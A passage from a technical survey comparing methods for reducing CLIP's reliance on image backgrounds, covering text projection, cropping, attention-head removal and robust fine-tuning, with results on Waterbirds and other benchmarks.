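PRISM, the method of Molahasani and colleagues, learns a projection matrix P from text alone. A language model lists likely spurious features for the classes and writes short scene descriptions that combine each class with each feature. PRISM then trains P on the embeddings of these descriptions. The loss pulls together descriptions of the same class in different contexts and pushes apart descriptions of different classes in the same context until their cosine similarity is below a set margin. To classify a picture, PRISM multiplies the CLIP embeddings of the picture and the prompts by P, then compares them.

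For ViT-L/14, PRISM raised worst-group accuracy from 36.4% to 84.2% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 84.0% on CelebA. These results are about as good as DAT's, and PRISM uses no labelled pictures. But Molahasani and colleagues show that a margin of 0.6 gave the best worst-group accuracy on these datasets, and they used a different learning rate for each. A user without labelled test pictures could not compare settings in this way.

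PRISM-mini, a simpler version, applies Chuang and colleagues' plain projection formula to the features that the language model lists. It reached 69.5% on Waterbirds, compared with the 45.3% that the PRISM paper reports for the original method. Since projecting the pictures as well as the prompts makes little difference, the improvement probably comes mostly from the choice of words. But with ResNet-50, PRISM-mini lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 75.8% to 70.3%.

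In *Compositionality with Primitives*, Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026) replaced the class prompts with "primitives", which are average embeddings of pictures that share an object or an attribute. To classify a bird, they compared its picture with the averages for the two kinds of bird and ignored the averages for backgrounds. The worst-group accuracy of CLIP's ViT-L/14 rose from 48.8% to 85.7% on Waterbirds and from 69.2% to 86.9% on CelebA.

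The method takes no group annotations or further training, but it does need class labels to determine which pictures to average. Averaging cancels the context only if the pictures of a class have varied backgrounds. Most birds in the Waterbirds training set are on their usual background, so averages from that set would still contain a lot of water or land. The gain may therefore come mainly from replacing the words "waterbird" and "landbird" with pictures of the birds. The same averages helped much less with DINOv2, a model trained on pictures without text. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 42.4% to between 48% and 50%.

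### When linear removal fails

Projection can also remove some information about the object if the chosen direction isn't purely about context. Water and waterbirds appear together so often that a prompt about water may partly encode waterbirds. In the two-coordinate example, a mixed direction might be (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1).

| Picture | Score for "waterbird" before | Score after removing (0, 1) | Score after removing (0.6, 0.8) |
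|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land, (0.4, −0.6) | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Waterbird on water, (0.4, 0.6) | 0.54 | 0.24 | −0.01 |

The "landbird" score is the negative of the "waterbird" score, so CLIP classifies a waterbird correctly when its "waterbird" score is positive. Removing the mixed direction still corrects the result for the waterbird on land, but it spoils the result for the waterbird on water, which CLIP had classified correctly by a wide margin. The water and the bird in that picture both point along the removed direction, so almost nothing of the picture's embedding remains.

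A small overlap between the harmful direction and the class does less harm. In Adila and colleagues' example of a landbird over water, the harmful direction is nine parts water and one part landbird, and the correction still gives the right answer. In the extreme case of Setlur and colleagues' simplified model, the text encoder gives "waterbird" and "water" the same embedding, so removing the water would also remove the class.

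Overlap could explain RoboShot's failure with ALIGN on Waterbirds. Average accuracy fell from 72.0% to 50.9%, about the level of random guessing, so the correction must have removed useful information about the birds. Overlap could also explain why plain projection harms results on CelebA, since prompts about gender may contain information about hair.

A context direction found in text may also differ from the direction in which images vary with that context, because CLIP's training doesn't force the two to match. If they are 30 degrees apart, removing the text direction leaves half of the image's context component, and at 60 degrees it leaves 87%. The effect on the predicted class depends on how far the class prompts extend along the remaining part.

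Molahasani and colleagues tested whether CLIP shows the same bias with text as with pictures by having it classify written scenes. It named the right kind of bird for at least 96% of the scenes with a usual background, but for only 33% and 42% of those in the two mismatched groups. CLIP therefore associates birds with backgrounds in text as well. But its accuracy on text doesn't closely match its accuracy on pictures. It classified 97% of the written scenes with a waterbird on water correctly, but only 60% of such pictures.

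Lu and colleagues suspect that a mismatch of this kind explains their poor results with ResNet-50, for which TIE* does slightly worse than no correction. DAT works much better with that model, which fits their explanation because DAT takes its information about context from pictures. However, DAT also uses class labels, which could account for the improvement instead. A more direct test would be to paste the same birds onto land and water backgrounds, average the change in their embeddings, and measure the angle between that average change and the text direction.

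Context may also take up more than one direction. "Water" covers lakes, surf and rivers, and removing one average direction could leave much of the variation between them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, found that demographic bias in models like CLIP is spread over several directions. Their method removes all the directions from which a linear classifier can predict the attribute, then adds back a neutral average. It improved four measures of fairness by an average of 18.5%, with little loss of task accuracy. They studied attributes of people, but the same problem could arise with backgrounds. Removing more directions also raises the risk of removing information about the object. Molahasani and colleagues add that a linear projection may miss biases too complex to be captured by a set of directions.

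Methods that start from words depend on a person or language model naming the right feature. With PRISM on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.0% when GPT-4o supplied the descriptions but 58.9% with a Llama 3.2 model, well below the 72.8% of zero-shot CLIP. A language model given only the class names also has no information about oddities in a particular set of pictures. Lu and colleagues give the example of a bird photograph with a prominent watermark. After TIE removed the water background, a map of the regions CLIP relied on still highlighted the watermark. The highlighted region moved to the bird only when they used the prompt "a photo with a watermark", which they could write because they had looked at the picture.

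## Can the background be masked, or the parts of the encoder that carry it disabled?

Both approaches raise the worst-group accuracy of CLIP's ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds by 17 to 33 percentage points. The gains on ordinary photographs are much smaller, partly because the background there often helps classification. Masking the background requires a way to find the object, and disabling parts of the encoder requires a person or another model to judge what each part does.

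### Cropping to the object without losing the context

Cropping a picture to the object removes most of the background, including any that would help identify the object. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, therefore classify both the crop and the full picture, then choose between the two answers.

1. A detector called OWLv2 draws boxes around objects of any kind. It gives each box k an objectness score w_k, which is high if the box seems to contain one whole object.
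2. The classifier predicts a class for each crop, with confidence p_k. The method keeps the crop with the highest product w_k p_k.
3. The classifier also predicts a class for the full picture, with confidence p_F. The crop's answer wins if w_k p_k > w_1 p_F, where w_1 is the highest objectness score in the picture. Otherwise the full picture's answer wins.

If the chosen crop also has the highest objectness score, the weights cancel and the method gives the answer with the higher confidence. In one example, CLIP labelled the full picture a tennis ball (89%) but the crop an apple (99%), so the method correctly answered "apple". In another, CLIP labelled a cropped car a plug (46%) but recognised it in the full picture (80%).

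The table shows SigLIP 2's accuracy without further training. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and places.

| Dataset | Full picture | Crop only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.12% | 77.15% | 82.41% |
| Hard ImageNet | 74.40% | 57.33% | 73.07% |
| CounterAnimal, easy | 91.95% | 90.96% | 92.58% |
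| CounterAnimal, hard | 82.42% | 83.02% | 84.31% |
| ImageNet-A | 60.93% | 64.63% | 65.87% |
| ObjectNet | 60.68% | 59.44% | 64.00% |

Cropping alone lowers accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet and by 17 on Hard ImageNet, whose objects are small and usually appear in typical surroundings. The combined method recovers almost all of the loss. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that part of its gain may come simply from using two predictions.

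On CounterAnimal, cropping narrows the gap between easy and hard photographs only from 9.5 to 7.9 points, and the combined method narrows it only to 8.3. A box around an animal still contains some background, but the small change fits Rubinstein and colleagues' finding that the background explains only part of the gap.

Some of the benefit also comes from enlarging the object. For a ConvNeXt network trained on ImageNet, cropping raised accuracy on the hard photographs from 71.6% to 77.6%, but the usual central crop, which needs no detector, reached 76.7%. Janouskova and colleagues do not report this comparison for SigLIP 2.

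The main weakness of the combined method is its detector. On Hard ImageNet, the detector often selects the wrong object, and the method beat using the full picture only when the detector was given the correct class name. An earlier method, Guided Cropping, uses the detector to search for the classes CLIP ranks as most likely, so it can miss the object if those classes are wrong. With CLIP's ViT-B/32, Guided Cropping gained 2.6 points on ImageNet-A, compared with 9.6 for the combined method.

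Choosing by confidence can also fail, because a misleading background may make the model very confident in a wrong answer. On Spawrious, a set of artificial dog pictures whose backgrounds change between training and testing, a fine-tuned ConvNeXt got 94.3% right from crops but 83.0% with the combined method. The drop was smaller for a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, whose worst-group accuracy was 92.1% with crops, 91.4% with the combined method and 88.5% with full pictures. There is no corresponding figure for CLIP.

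*Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) describes a rule that could better protect the answer from the crop. The rule accepts the first classifier's answer if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise takes the more confident of the two classifiers' answers. If the first classifier sees only the crop, a confident error on the full picture cannot override an answer from the crop that exceeds the threshold.

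### Subtracting an estimate of the background's score

Peng and colleagues' counterfactual calibration method, published in October 2025, estimates the scores CLIP would give the object alone and the background alone, without needing a detector.

1. The method splits the image embedding x into contributions from the patches of the picture.
2. It compares each patch's contribution with the class prompts. Patches that match a class well count mostly as object, and the rest count mostly as background. Two weighted averages then give an object embedding o and a background embedding b.
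3. For each class prompt t, it subtracts the background's score from the picture's score: ⟨x, t⟩ − ⟨b, t⟩.
4. It mixes the object with many other backgrounds b_m, as αo + (1 − α)b_m, and rescales each mixture to length 1. From the mixture's score it subtracts the score of b_m alone, then averages over the backgrounds.
5. The final score is a weighted average of the results of steps 3 and 4, with a weight of 0.6 to 0.8 on step 4.

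The new backgrounds can be photographs of places, backgrounds from other test pictures, or scene descriptions written by a language model. The table shows the accuracy of ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds with each source.

| Group | Zero-shot | Photographs | Other test pictures | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 95.3% | 92.8% | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 52.5% | 93.1% | 89.0% | 94.0% |
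| Waterbird on land | 71.0% | 86.8% | 85.7% | 83.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 92.5% | 82.1% | 90.8% | 80.8% |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 52.5% to between 80.8% and 85.7%. It also rises for the other three models, for example from 34.6% to as much as 79.2% for ViT-B/32. But accuracy for waterbirds on water falls in every column, and with two of the three sources they become the worst group.

The fourth step may explain this. Without the rescaling, its result for one background simplifies to

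⟨αo + (1 − α)b_m, t⟩ − ⟨b_m, t⟩ = α(⟨o, t⟩ − ⟨b_m, t⟩)

So the step amounts to subtracting the new backgrounds' average score from the object's score. Rescaling changes the size of the two terms but normally not their signs. If most of the new backgrounds show water, the subtraction lowers the score for "waterbird" relative to "landbird" in every picture. All eight Waterbirds descriptions that Peng and colleagues print are of watery places, such as a marsh, a lagoon and a lake. A general shift towards "landbird" also raises average accuracy, because 78% of the test pictures show landbirds. But this shift can't fully explain the improvement, because accuracy on waterbirds on land rises too.

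The method may also mistake background for the object, because it identifies the object by comparing patches with the class prompts, and a patch of lake can match the word "waterbird". Someone also has to choose suitable scenes. For the photographs, Peng and colleagues picked 16 types of place by hand for each dataset. They also report the best round of their experiments instead of an average, which probably makes the results look somewhat better.

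On UrbanCars, accuracy improved less on pictures with an unusual background, where improvement was most needed, than on the usual combinations. With ViT-L/14, it rose from 32.8% to between 34.8% and 36.0% on pictures with an unusual background, while on the usual combinations it rose from 80.4% to between 83.2% and 88.4%.

### Splitting the embedding into attention heads

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, introduced the split that counterfactual calibration starts from. Each layer of a Vision Transformer contains several attention heads. A head reads information from the patches and adds its output to a running total, which becomes the image embedding at the end. The affinity with a prompt t is therefore a sum:

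A(x, t) = Σ_h ⟨c_h(x), t⟩ + ⟨r(x), t⟩

Here c_h(x) is the direct contribution of head h, and r(x) is everything else, including the contributions of the MLPs, the other main component of each layer. This remainder matters little for classification. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each MLP's contribution with its average over many pictures, ViT-L/14's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Nearly all the direct effect comes from the last four attention layers, which together have 64 heads in this model.

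The TextSpan algorithm finds descriptions of what an attention head responds to. It starts with 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT and picks the one whose embedding accounts for the most variation in the head's output across pictures. It then removes that embedding's direction from the output and repeats the search. One head's top descriptions included "Urban park greenery" and "Cozy home interior", so it seems to respond to location. Other heads had descriptions of colours, textures or shapes.

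Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions, marked the heads related to location, and replaced each head's output with its average over many pictures. The invented example below shows how this can correct the prediction for a waterbird on land. The numbers are contributions to the "waterbird" score minus the "landbird" score.

| Part of the encoder | Original | Location heads averaged |
|---|---|---|
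| Heads that respond to the bird | +0.016 | +0.016 |
| Heads that respond to location | −0.022 | −0.002 |
| Everything else | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Total | −0.005 | +0.015 |

The next table gives their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds. For comparison, they removed ten random heads and report the best of five attempts.

| Model | Zero-shot | Location heads removed | Ten random heads removed, best of five |
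|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

The labels clearly help with ViT-L/14. The evidence is weaker for ViT-B/16, because the best of the random attempts achieves more than half of the same gain.

The method needs no labelled pictures, but a person has to interpret the descriptions, and some heads have no clear role. It also ignores indirect effects. A head in an early layer can pass information about the background to later heads, so removing the location heads at the end doesn't remove that information from the others.

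### Finding heads by comparing right and wrong answers

*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents Locate-Then-Correct, a method that uses labelled pictures instead of a human reader. It uses only pictures with a mismatched background, such as waterbirds on land.

1. For each picture, the method records which head contributes most to the difference between the two class scores.
2. It compares the pictures that CLIP gets wrong with those it gets right. Heads that stand out more often in the wrong answers count as spurious, and heads that stand out more often in the right answers count as useful.
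3. It replaces the output of the spurious heads with their average.
4. GPT-4o lists visual differences between the classes, and the method doubles the component of each useful head along the corresponding text directions. RoboShot does the same to the whole embedding.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 49.7% to 73.3% for ViT-B/16, from 44.5% to 74.6% for ViT-L/14 and from 50.3% to 71.3% for ViT-H/14. Boosting the useful heads helped more than removing the spurious ones, whereas most of RoboShot's gain came from removal. This is probably because boosting a few selected heads amplifies less of the background than boosting the whole embedding.

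Labelling the backgrounds takes a lot of work because mismatched pictures are rare. The Waterbirds training set has only 240 of them among 4,795 pictures, although Yeo and colleagues found the best heads with as little as a fifth of the labels. CLIP can also predict the background labels. Its predictions worked as well as the true labels for the two larger models, but ViT-B/16 reached only 61.8% with them.

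### Removing part of a head

One head can carry several kinds of information. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, therefore divide each head into smaller parts using its weights. A matrix W determines what a head does with the information it reads, and singular value decomposition writes that matrix as a sum:

W = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each term takes the component of the input along the direction u_i, scales it by σ_i, and outputs the result along the direction v_i. Setting σ_i to zero removes that term and leaves the rest of the head unchanged.

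The last four layers of ViT-L/14 have 4,096 such terms. The method describes each writing direction as a combination of five concepts from ConceptNet, a large public database of words and phrases. It favours concepts that fit the direction and are related to each other. One direction's concepts include "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "southern california". GPT-5-mini then rates from 1 to 5 how closely each set of concepts relates to background or location, and the method removes every term rated 3 or higher.

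This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.9% to 70.6% and overall accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%. Removing the same number of random terms instead lowered worst-group accuracy to 45.1% on average over five attempts, so the choice of terms matters.

Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free. It needs no pictures from the task, but it uses the average embedding of a large photo collection to match the directions to concepts. The result also depends on GPT-5-mini's ratings. For example, a direction for "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter" gets a single rating, although it is partly about clothing and partly about scenery.

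### One method in four studies

All four studies tested removing location heads from ViT-L/14, so their results can be compared. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | Study | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing location heads | Gandelsman and colleagues | 47.7% | 72.9% | 25.2 |
| Removing location heads | Peng and colleagues | 52.5% | 75.3% | 22.7 |
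| Removing location heads (set to zero) | Gentile and colleagues | 47.9% | 68.0% | 20.1 |
| Removing location heads | Yeo and colleagues | 44.5% | 61.8% | 17.3 |
| Removing singular vectors | Gentile and colleagues | 47.9% | 70.6% | 22.7 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | Yeo and colleagues | 44.5% | 74.6% | 30.1 |
| Counterfactual calibration | Peng and colleagues | 52.5% | 80.8–85.7% | 28.3–33.2 |

The gain from removing location heads varies by 8 points between studies, so only comparisons within a study are very informative. Within studies, editing singular vectors is 2.6 points better than removing whole heads. Counterfactual calibration is 6 to 10 points better than removing heads, and Locate-Then-Correct is 13 points better, but these two methods also use more information than the head labels provide.

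### When the removed part was useful

Removing heads can also destroy information that the task needs. When Peng and colleagues removed the location heads of ViT-B/16, its average accuracy on UrbanCars fell from 63.1% to 53.9%.

| Pictures in UrbanCars | Zero-shot | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Usual combination | 82.0% | 58.0% |
| Unusual background | 37.2% | 50.8% |
| Unusual second object | 70.0% | 52.8% |

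The background now makes little difference, but accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Either the removed heads also carried information about the cars, or CLIP had been relying on the scene because it could barely tell the two types of car apart. In the second case, removing the background can't help unless the prompts describe the cars better.

Yeo and colleagues found that, for Waterbirds, the attention heads their method marks as spurious respond to both the bird and its background. Removing these heads hardly affected CLIP's ability to recognise the background, while removing a different set reduced it sharply. They conclude that the first set links birds with backgrounds, and that it is better to remove this link than all knowledge of the background. For gender and occupation, however, the two sets were identical, so the method could not remove the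 link between them without also removing information about gender.

They also applied the methods to the hard photographs in CounterAnimal, using the spurious heads they had already found on Waterbirds. Locate-Then-Correct raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, depending on the model, and removing the labelled location heads lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points. Heads that mislead CLIP about two kinds of bird on pasted backgrounds may help it recognise animals in real photographs.

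## Can fine-tuning preserve core features?

Fine-tuning continues CLIP's training on pictures from a particular task. It usually raises accuracy on that task, but it can make the model more dependent on context. Several methods reduce this effect. The best-documented one, dual risk minimization, raises a fine-tuned ViT-B/16's score on pictures from new sources by 3 to 5 points over a strong earlier method. Gains on Waterbirds are much larger, but the best results there come from classifiers trained on Waterbirds labels, so those results are no longer zero-shot.

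### Why fine-tuning can strengthen the reliance on context

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average loss on the training pictures. Any feature that predicts the class lowers this loss, whether or not it defines the class. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, a model that classifies by background alone is wrong on 5% of the pictures.

Fine-tuning can also damage useful features that CLIP has learned. The usual procedure replaces the text prompts with a new linear classifier on top of the image encoder. This classifier starts with random weights, and the encoder's features change considerably as both adapt to the training images. Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning ViT-B/16 this way on ImageNet raised its accuracy on ImageNet itself from 68.3% to 81.4% but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 58.7% to 54.8%. The largest losses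 were on ImageNet-A (from 50.0% to 37.8%) and on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R (from 77.7% to 66.1%).

Two earlier remedies, FLYP and WiSE-FT, are now standard baselines. FLYP ("fine-tune like you pre-train") keeps the text encoder and trains both encoders with CLIP's contrastive loss, using class prompts as captions. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the original CLIP.

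FLYP does better than ordinary fine-tuning on the shifted ImageNet sets, but it can still increase the influence of the background. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with FLYP and tested it on Waterbirds without further training. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points for landbirds on water and by 4.4 points for waterbirds on land, while it rose slightly for birds on their usual backgrounds. The model may have learned this from ImageNet, where most photographs of animals show them in typical surroundings. The effect depends on the training method. In the same study, FLYP lowered worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 21.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it slightly, to 27.1%.

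Zaazou and Thomas looked for the change in the embeddings themselves. They put the same birds on land and on water and computed

sensitivity = ‖μ_land − μ_water‖ / √(σ²_land + σ²_water)

where μ is the average embedding on each background and σ² is the variance around it. They then fine-tuned the encoder on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird is on its usual background. CLIP's sensitivity rose from 30.4 to 38.5 and SigLIP 2's from 36.8 to 45.1.

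### Average loss with a limit on the worst case

Dual risk minimization, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes what the training minimises. A domain d is a source of pictures, such as one group of wildlife cameras, and the risk in that domain is the average loss there:

R_d(θ) = E_d [ −log p_θ(y | x) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights. Training pictures come from one domain, s. Ordinary training minimises R_s alone, which encourages the use of any helpful context. Minimising the worst risk over all domains would discourage this, but it would also discard context that helps in most places. Li and colleagues' compromise is to minimise the training risk while keeping the worst case below some limit α:

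minimise R_s(θ) subject to max_d R_d(θ) ≤ α

A very high limit gives ordinary training, and a very low one gives pure worst-case training. The standard way to handle such a limit is to turn it into a penalty, which gives the dual problem:

max over λ′ ≥ 0 of { min over θ of [ R_s(θ) + λ′ max_d R_d(θ) ] − λ′α }

The multiplier λ′ acts as a price on the worst-case risk. If that risk is above α, a higher price pushes it down, and if it is below α, the price can fall to zero. Once the best value λ* is known, the term λ*α is a constant, so the problem becomes

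minimise R_s(θ) + λ* max_d R_d(θ)

Li and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same solution value. Their proof relies on the risk being convex in the model's predicted probabilities. A neural network's risk isn't convex in its weights, so the theorem is better read as motivation for the method than as a guarantee about the trained network. They set λ to whichever whole number from 1 to 5 gives the highest accuracy on validation pictures from the training domain.

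The worst-case term is still impossible to compute, because nobody has pictures from every possible domain. Li and colleagues argue that if the domains are varied enough, any use of non-core features will fail in at least one of them, so the model with the lowest worst-case risk must use core features only. Let p_c(y | x) be the best possible prediction from the core features of picture x. They replace the worst-case risk with the loss measured against this prediction on the training pictures:

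R_c(θ) = E_s [ −Σ_y p_c(y | x) log p_θ(y | x) ]

These predictions serve as soft labels, which spread the probability over several classes instead of assigning it all to one. For example, the soft label for a half-hidden animal is less certain.

This replacement is plausible but doesn't guarantee a low worst-case risk. The soft labels apply to the same training pictures, where animals and backgrounds still occur together, so a model could match the labels partly by using the background. Li and colleagues assume that the training pictures are varied enough for this to work poorly.

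### From descriptions to soft labels

The true p_c is unknown, so Li and colleagues estimate it with the original CLIP and the concept descriptions, whose scores fell sharply when they removed the object from a picture. A plain softmax of these scores gives absent classes too much probability, so the method rescales the scores for each class separately. It first computes ξ(x, y) = exp(A(x, t_y)/τ), where t_y is the description of class y, and then

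γ(x, y) = [ ξ(x, y) − min ξ(x′, y) ] / [ max ξ(x′, y) − min ξ(x′, y) ]

where the minimum and maximum run over the training pictures x′ labelled y. This is min-max normalisation. The cougar picture that best matches the description of a cougar gets γ = 1, and the one that matches it worst gets γ = 0.

The soft label gives the true class the probability γ and divides the remaining 1 − γ among the other classes in proportion to their γ values. For example, if a picture of a cougar has γ = 0.7 for "cougar", 0.2 for "ocelot" and 0.05 for "zebra", ocelot and zebra share the remaining 0.3 four to one. The soft label is then 70% cougar, 24% ocelot and 6% zebra.

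The exponential makes this scale steep. If the affinities of cougar pictures with their description run from 0.22 to 0.28 and τ is 0.01, a picture at 0.26 gets a γ of only 0.13, although its affinity is two thirds of the way up the range. The picture with the lowest affinity gets a soft label that gives its true class zero probability. These labels would be poor targets on their own, but the first term of the loss still uses the true class. For classes other than the true one, γ can be negative, because each class's minimum covers only pictures labelled with that class. Li and colleagues don't explain how they handle this.

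The complete objective uses a different set of prompts for each term:

minimise R_s(θ; default prompts) + λ R_c(θ; concept descriptions)

Li and colleagues use FLYP's contrastive loss for the first term, so the method is identical to FLYP when λ = 0. The original CLIP computes the soft labels once, before fine-tuning begins. The formula works only for training pictures because it needs each picture's true class.

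After training, the same image encoder can classify with either set of prompts. The method mixes the two sets of probabilities:

p(y | x) = β p_default(y | x) + (1 − β) p_description(y | x), with β = 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 3, the descriptions have three quarters of the weight. The default prompts are meant to contribute useful context, and the descriptions are meant to keep the prediction tied to the object.

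### Results on new cameras, regions and styles

The table shows ViT-B/16's results on data that differ from the training data. The ImageNet figures are average accuracies over five shifted test sets. The iWildCam test pictures come from cameras in new locations, and the score is F1 (a combination of precision and recall) averaged over species. The FMoW task is to classify land use in satellite images, and the table gives the accuracy for the region of the world where it is lowest.

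| Method | ImageNet, shifted sets | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 58.7 | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.8 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| FLYP | 60.2 | 35.6 | 41.3 |
| FLYP with WiSE-FT | 63.2 | 37.1 | 42.0 |
| Dual risk minimization | 63.2 | 40.0 | 45.9 |
| Dual risk minimization with WiSE-FT | 64.0 | 41.4 | 46.1 |

Every row except zero-shot CLIP uses class labels from the task. The gains come with little loss of in-distribution performance. Compared with FLYP, dual risk minimization scores 0.6 points lower on ImageNet and 1.9 points higher on iWildCam, and matches it on FMoW. Training takes about 20% longer.

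On ImageNet, much of dual risk minimization's advantage seems to come from staying close to the original CLIP. FLYP lowers accuracy on ImageNet-R from 77.7% to 71.4%, while dual risk minimization keeps it at 77.8%. Averaging FLYP's weights with the original ones gives the same overall result as dual risk minimization, 63.2%, without using any descriptions. The descriptions add more on iWildCam and FMoW, where the original CLIP performs poorly and weight averaging gains only 1.5 and 0.7 points.

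None of these tests isolates the background. Images from new cameras differ in scenery, but also in lighting, angle and mixture of species. Li and colleagues did not repeat their removal test on the fine-tuned models, which would have shown more directly whether fine-tuning made the scores depend more on the object.

They did test which parts of the method matter, using ViT-L/14 on iWildCam.

| Variant | iWildCam test set like the training data | New cameras |
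|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.8 | 49.2 |
| Default prompts only at test time | 60.4 | 45.1 |
| Descriptions only at test time | 54.8 | 47.2 |
| First term only (FLYP) | 56.0 | 41.9 |
| Second term only | 51.7 | 46.3 |
| True labels in place of soft labels | 57.3 | 45.1 |
| Soft labels without normalisation | 32.1 | 24.2 |

The full method beats FLYP by 7.3 points on new cameras. A version that uses the ordinary true labels in the second term gains 3.2 points, so those must come from the extra prompts and the mixed classifier. The soft labels account for the other 4.1. Joint training also matters, because averaging the predictions of two models trained separately, one on each term, reached only 45.7.

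Without normalisation, the score on new cameras falls to 24.2, compared with FLYP's 41.9, so the raw description scores make poor training labels even though they respond strongly to the object. But the comparison changes two things at once, because the normalised labels also treat the true class separately, while the raw softmax does not use it. Zero-shot CLIP is so often wrong on this dataset that many of the raw labels probably favour the wrong species.

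Less accurate descriptions lowered the score only slightly. With ViT-B/16, Llama-3-8B's descriptions led to a score of 39.2 on new cameras, compared with 40.0 for GPT-4's more accurate ones. Roth and colleagues found that random words could replace descriptions in zero-shot prompts, so random words would be a useful control here too. The closest comparison is with soft labels made from default prompts, which scored 45.1 with ViT-L/14, no better than the true labels. This suggests that the content of the descriptions contributes to the result.

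### Penalising new links with spurious phrases

StarFT instead specifies what the model should not learn. A language model generates a list of possible spurious features, such as "background", and then phrases for each, such as "in the mountains" or "on the beach". During fine-tuning, the method adds these phrases to the class prompts and compares every picture with the altered prompts of the other classes. An extra loss keeps the resulting probabilities close to those of the original CLIP, so fine-tuning shouldn't strengthen the link between a picture and its scenery.

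On ImageNet, StarFT and dual risk minimization perform almost equally well from the same starting model. They average 64.4% and 64.3% over the four shifted sets that both studies used, compared with about 60.6% for FLYP. StarFT uses text about the object's surroundings and dual risk minimization uses text about the object itself, so the content of the text may not be the main reason for the gain over FLYP.

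Kim and colleagues' own breakdown supports this conclusion. Adding the extra loss with the plain class prompts raised average accuracy on the shifted sets from 60.6% to 63.2%. Using random words after the class name raised it to 63.8%, and using the spurious phrases instead raised it to 64.2%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from keeping the model close to the original CLIP. The phrases help more with accuracy on ImageNet itself, which falls to 80.4% with the plain prompts but stays at 82.7% with the spurious phrases. Random words again provide most of the benefit, with an accuracy of 82.3%.

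Preserving the original model cannot by itself explain the result on Waterbirds. After fine-tuning on ImageNet with StarFT, CLIP's worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 40.2%, although the model had not trained on Waterbirds. ImageNet contains many kinds of birds, so the training may have improved the recognition of birds while the extra loss kept the influence of the scenery from growing. The breakdown with random words covers only the ImageNet tests, so it doesn't show whether the spurious phrases were needed for the gain on Waterbirds.

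### Training the encoder to give one embedding on every background

Zaazou and Thomas's method, from May 2026, trains the image encoder to ignore backgrounds directly. They call it background-invariant anchor pre-training, although it starts from a finished CLIP or SigLIP 2 model. It has two phases:

1. A frozen copy of the encoder, f*, computes a target for each cut-out object. The method pastes the object onto K random backgrounds, averages the K embeddings and rescales the average to length 1. The result is the object's anchor, a.
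2. The method pastes the object onto new random backgrounds and trains the encoder f to give each composite x̂ an embedding that points in the same direction as the anchor. The loss is

loss = 1 − cos( f(x̂), a )

The first phase depends on the additive structure of CLIP's embeddings. In an invented example with one object coordinate and one context coordinate, a heron on four backgrounds has the embeddings (0.5, 0.6), (0.5, −0.4), (0.5, 0.3) and (0.5, −0.5). Their average is (0.5, 0), which keeps the heron and removes the context. In a real model, the average background part isn't zero, but it is about the same for every class because the backgrounds are random, so it doesn't favour any class. The leftover variation shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

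For the Waterbirds tests, Zaazou and Thomas used about 5,000 birds, with K = 10 and five backgrounds per bird in the second phase. The loss needs only the outline of each bird, not class labels. They left the text encoder unchanged, so the model can still classify with prompts. The next table shows the accuracy of ViT-B/16 models without any classifier trained on Waterbirds.

| Method | CLIP, average | CLIP, worst group | SigLIP 2, average | SigLIP 2, worst group |
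|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 74.5% | 51.3% | 72.4% | 50.9% |
| RoboShot | 76.3% | 58.0% | 74.7% | 54.8% |
| Anchor pre-training | 87.3% | 72.1% | 88.7% | 59.1% |

These results are zero-shot in the sense that the model never sees a Waterbirds label, but the training pictures closely resemble the test pictures. In both sets, the birds come from CUB, and the backgrounds also share a source. Zaazou and Thomas excluded every bird in the Waterbirds validation and test sets from the training pictures. RoboShot was not trained on pictures of pasted birds.

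For SigLIP 2, average accuracy rises by 16 points but worst-group accuracy by only 8. A bias towards one class could explain the difference. In a separate zero-shot test after anchor pre-training, CLIP recognised 94% of landbirds but only 75% of waterbirds. The accuracy for all waterbirds is close to the worst-group accuracy of 72.1%, so the background probably now has little effect on whether waterbirds are recognised, and the remaining errors are due more to the word "waterbird". Zaazou and Thomas used the plain class names, so species names, which helped so much in Sahoo and colleagues' test, might add to the gain.

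### When the classifier also learns from Waterbirds labels

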